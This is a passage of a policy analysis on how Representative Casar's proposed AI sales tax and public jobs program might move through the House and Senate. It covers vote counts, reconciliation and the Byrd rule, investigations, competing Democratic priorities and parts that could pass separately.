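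If a version of Casar's bill passed the House, it would go to the Senate Finance Committee. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is in line to chair that committee, favors taxing the AI industry but has proposed a tax on data centers instead of the tax in Casar's bill. Bernie Sanders, who is likely to lead the Senate committee that handles labor, would probably be more supportive of public jobs.

Casar argues that a large majority will help progressives. In a memo to his caucus, he wrote that small majorities let corporate interests block popular bills "by recruiting a small number of opponents" (Mollman, 2026, *Progressives lay out plan to test Trump on his economic promises*). The arithmetic supports his argument. If every member voted and every Republican opposed an AI tax, the industry would need 43 Democrats to defeat it, whereas it would have needed only three if Democrats had held 220 seats.

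ABC News' *House Democrats plan a first 100-days agenda if they sweep to power* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the New Democrat Coalition, which is more moderate than the Progressive Caucus, as the largest caucus among House Democrats. A large majority also lets party leaders pass bills without every progressive, so Casar can't demand an AI tax in exchange for a few decisive votes. The Progressive Caucus, with more than 100 members, could still block any bill that Republicans unanimously opposed, but Casar has shown no sign of wanting to use it to block bills. He told the Associated Press in October that progressives "want to pass things".

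### What investigations could add

Casar's memo also calls for investigations of AI companies that are "putting jobs and lives at risk". Democrats plan many investigations of the technology industry, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) provides a running list, with separate categories for AI companies, chips and data centers. Incoming chairs can already send letters asking companies for information. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), another law firm briefing, predicts subpoenas early in 2027, once the committees have organized and adopted their rules.

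Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many tokens they give away or use internally, so outsiders can't estimate what a tax on those tokens would raise. This is one of the bill's largest gaps. The House Ways and Means Committee could demand the figures in an investigation, and the Joint Committee on Taxation could use them to estimate revenue. Companies would resist sharing data that might help their competitors, but a committee can keep it confidential.

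Congressional investigators may spend most of their time on other issues. WilmerHale expects committees to examine chip exports, military uses of AI, cyberattacks and how companies test their models before release. In late November Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia. This work would do little to determine how much AI is reducing employment or how to tax AI.

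### The Democrats' opening agenda

The law firm WilmerHale says that AI is "poised to top the new Congress's agenda in January", but it is describing AI policy as a whole, not this bill in particular. The firm also has an interest in telling companies to prepare, since its clients include some that Congress may investigate. House Democrats' plans for the first 100 days put health care and the cost of living first.

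| Source | Early priorities |
|---|---|
| Jeffries before the election, as ABC News reported | Health insurance tax credits, reversing Medicaid cuts, ending the Iran war, undoing tariffs |
| Jeffries in late November | The PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union |
| Casar in early December | A minimum wage of $20 to $25 an hour, a ban on stock trading by politicians |

In a November 25 interview, transcribed in *Speaker-Designate Jeffries on Meidas Touch* (2026), Congressman Hakeem Jeffries answered "Absolutely" when the host asked whether the House would pass the PRO Act in the first 100 days. *The Jeffries Agenda* (2026), by the activist group Black Power War Room, sorts 20 of his promises into six areas, none of which is AI.

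These promises will also keep the two committees busy. The PRO Act and the minimum wage fall under the education and labor committee, while tariffs and the health insurance tax credits fall under Ways and Means. An AI tax could still get a hearing in the spring, but a markup would have to compete with bills the Speaker has publicly promised to pass.

Casar has prioritized other measures. He is promoting a "battleship bill", a package meant to appeal to voters in Democratic, Republican and swing districts. The Gilmer Mirror lists federal money for child care, higher overtime pay, limits on what utilities can charge, and action against companies that use AI and personal data to raise prices, but not an AI tax. Democracy Now!'s *Congressional Progressive Caucus Unveils “Affordability Agenda” Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026) described a similar package in May, before Casar had proposed his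 tax. The tax's absence from the December list is more significant because he had by then spent months promoting it.

He may have decided that a tax on AI fits badly in a package about prices, because opponents would say the tax raises them. He still speaks out about the industry, and credits some of the caucus's new members with winning on promises to crack down on "the AI billionaires and their data centers".

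### A separate bill

The simplest route is for the House to pass a new version as a standalone bill and send it to the Senate. The table shows how many votes each stage would take if every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill. It uses WilmerHale's count of 55 Democratic senators from mid-November, when one race was still undecided. If Democrats won that seat, they would need one fewer Republican vote in the Senate.

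| Stage | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 55 | 12 |

The filibuster lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Democrats might be able to win over five Republicans for some AI bills, but no Republican senator has endorsed a tax on AI sales, including Josh Hawley and Bernie Moreno, who are open to higher corporate taxes. Senate Democrats could change the rules to end the filibuster, but the bill would still face a presidential veto.

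Mollman reports that Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won. Casar's memo cites Trump's more encouraging remark that he did not want to sit there for two years "vetoing everything". Casar wants to send him bills on policies he has supported, such as lower drug prices and a cap on credit card interest. An AI tax doesn't fit that plan, because Trump has made no comparable promise and in August he attacked the movement against data centers.

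Democrats might still want Trump to veto an AI tax. Casar wrote that vetoes of popular bills would help elect a Democratic president who could sign them. A veto of the AI tax could help in this way if voters were losing their jobs and blamed AI. If unemployment stayed low, Republicans could present a vote for the bill as a vote to tax a tool that millions of people use every day.

Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, two and a half weeks after the 120th Congress does. A bill that Casar introduces in 2027 would therefore face Trump's veto until it expired, and Casar would have to introduce it a third time for a new president to sign it. If the new president signed it in the spring of 2029, the tax would apply to AI sales from the spring of 2030 at the earliest, because the bill gives companies a year before the tax begins.

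### Reconciliation

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that prevents the minority from filibustering tax and spending measures, so the Senate can pass them by simple majority. Democrats would need 51 votes, since Vice President Vance, a Republican, would break a tie against them. With 55 senators, they could lose four votes from their own side and still pass a measure.

Congress must first pass a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. For Casar's bill, the resolution would have to instruct the tax and labor committees in both chambers, because instructions to the tax committees alone would cover the tax but not the grants.

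Democrats are already planning a reconciliation bill. Tim Kaine of Virginia, who will chair the Senate Budget Committee, expects it to come together in March or April, according to *Elections Have Consequences* (Beeton, 2026). It would reverse cuts to Medicaid and food assistance and restore the health insurance tax credits. These measures are expensive; in 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that making the tax credits permanent would alone cost about $350 billion over ten years.

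Casar's tax could help pay for that bill, but only a little at first. If taxable AI sales stayed at $100 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise less than $30 billion over ten years. At $1 trillion a year, it would raise close to $300 billion, and party leaders would find the tax much more attractive. They would also be tempted to spend the money on health care instead of the jobs program that Casar designed the tax to fund.

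The jobs program would be harder to keep in the bill because of the Byrd rule. Under this rule, any senator can challenge parts of a reconciliation bill that do not affect the budget, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to another purpose. The Senate parliamentarian advises on each challenge, and keeping a part that breaks the rule takes 60 votes.

The tax should survive because it raises revenue. The grants should too, if the bill provides the money directly. The requirements for the jobs are more doubtful. The trust fund's income limits how much the agency can spend, so requiring health coverage or paid leave would change how many jobs it could fund but not how much the government spent. Democrats could argue that the requirements are simply conditions for receiving federal money. In 2021, the parliamentarian advised against including a $15 minimum wage in a reconciliation bill,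 even though the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. The case for rules that apply only to federally funded jobs is stronger than the case for a national minimum wage, but the outcome is uncertain.

Losing the requirements would matter a great deal to unions. A sympathetic Labor Department could ask for the same benefits when choosing which applicants to fund, but Trump's probably would not.

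The bill would also have to avoid adding to deficits in later years, which it could do even though its own tax would fund the entire program. Official estimates usually subtract about a quarter of the revenue from an excise tax, because companies that pay it have less profit or pay lower wages, which reduces revenue from other taxes. If the tax raised $3 billion a year, the net gain would be about $2.3 billion. If the Work Protection Administration spent all $3 billion, the estimators would find that the bill increased the deficit. Congress could solve this by putting only part of the revenue into the trust fund, which would mean fewer jobs, or by raising the tax rate.

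Trump could still veto the planned bill, and he might well do so even without an AI tax, because it would undo cuts he signed into law in 2025. If he did, adding the tax would get Casar a recorded vote in both chambers but no money for jobs. The tax could also lead some moderates to stop supporting the health care provisions, which is a good reason for party leaders to leave it out.

### A wider AI or tax bill

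Parts of Casar's plan could instead go into a larger bill that Trump might sign. The best-known candidate is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced to regulate the most advanced AI models. It will also expire in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the election hurt the president and AI companies are softening their opposition to regulation. He does not mention a tax, even among the more radical ideas he considers possible, such as strict liability for AI developers and a halt to data center construction.

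A safety bill has some Republican support, and adding a tax would put that at risk. The tax would also involve the Ways and Means Committee, another committee that could delay the bill. Supporters of safety rules might reasonably oppose adding the tax, since Congress could consider it separately.

A tax might help as part of a bargain over state AI laws. Leading the Future and its donors want a single federal law that overrides those laws, as Gage explains. That would be worth a lot to companies that would otherwise have to follow dozens of different laws, so Democrats could ask them to accept a tax in return, though it would have to be very small for Republicans to agree. It would also be awkward for Casar to propose the deal, because he has criticized earlier attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

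The tax could be included in a general tax bill, but lawmakers writing one would have alternatives that do not require valuing tokens. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group that seeks compromises between the parties, examined broader changes such as a higher corporate rate, fewer tax incentives and smaller tax breaks for income from capital. Leddy reports that the center considers these changes simpler and more durable than a targeted AI tax, and able to raise more money. A higher corporate rate might also win over Hawley or Moreno.

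Casar's jobs program could survive this change even if his tax did not. A trust fund for public jobs could receive a fixed share of corporate tax revenue, or of Wyden's data center tax, and the grants would work the same way. Job creation would no longer be tied to AI sales, but Casar could still present the result as a success if the jobs existed.

### Parts that could pass on their own

The easiest part of the bill to save is the $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work. The bureau already has legal authority to collect data on employment, pay and hours, so Congress could add the money to an annual spending bill with instructions on how to use it. This would increase the bureau's budget of roughly $700 million by about 3%. Republicans such as Jim Banks already support this kind of research, and a senator could vote for the funding while opposing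 the tax.

A spending bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. But Congress has to pass some spending bills every year to keep the government open, and a small item that neither party strongly opposes can pass as part of one. The next full opportunity is the budget for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.

Congress could fund a trial of the jobs program in the same way. At $80,000 a job, $240 million would pay for 3,000 jobs for a year, enough to compare results across a few cities. Republicans would be less willing to support this than research, and Trump's Labor Department would run it. A department that disliked the program could choose weak applicants or delay the grants, and the poor results would then count against public jobs in 2029.

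Congress could also fund the training through a spending bill, since the money would go to existing programs. That would be easy to pass but would leave out most of what is distinctive about Casar's plan.
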